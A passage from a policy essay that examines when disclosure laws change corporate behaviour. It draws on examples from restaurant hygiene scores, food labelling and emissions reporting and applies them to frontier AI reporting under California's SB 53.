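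Disclosure puts pressure on companies when the people who see it can punish them. Mining companies had to worry about their shareholders, and fracking companies about their neighbors. Most of the people a frontier developer might harm have no similar power to punish it, so legislators are a more promising audience. Facilities in the carbon program apparently reduced emissions partly because they feared new laws, and AI developers have good reason to fear them too. That pressure would weaken if Congress blocked state rules on AI development without replacing them.

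**Disclosure tends to work better when the information is easy to use.** When Yelp began showing San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to the others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced intentions by a further 9 percent. Water utilities' reports to customers are a partial exception. In *Poor accessibility of water utilities' consumer confidence reports*, Vedachalam and Nicholas examined 268 of them and found that they communicated risk badly, yet violations had still fallen. Clear writing matters less if the reports work by informing the managers who prepare them.

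Frontier AI reports are too technical for most people, so their effect will depend on specialists such as METR and the Midas Project, and on journalists who follow their work. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, including Bommasani and Ho, 2026) similarly recommends making disclosure laws useful to experts who can explain the results to everyone else.

Shen and colleagues were writing about laws on training data, but they describe three places where any disclosure law can fail between publication and a change in conduct:

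- **The law asks for the wrong information.** They call this the specification gap. A musician who wants to know whether a developer trained on a particular song learns little from a general summary of the data. Similarly, someone who wants to know how dangerous a model is learns little from a description of how its developer "approaches" testing.
- **Nobody checks the information.** In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. But from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Food inspectors can at least buy a product and test it. California officials can't do the same with an unreleased model.
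- **Accurate information changes nothing, or changes the wrong thing.** After companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it, because a company was less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. A developer could likewise protect itself by warning that every model might be dangerous, which would tell readers nothing about any of them.

SB 53 keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential, so competitors can't learn from them and journalists can't ask about them. If Tomar is right that reporting carbon emissions to the EPA had no effect until the agency published the data, California can't assume that these filings will change what developers do. Secrecy may still be necessary for security, but then someone in the state government would have to read the filings closely and question the developer.
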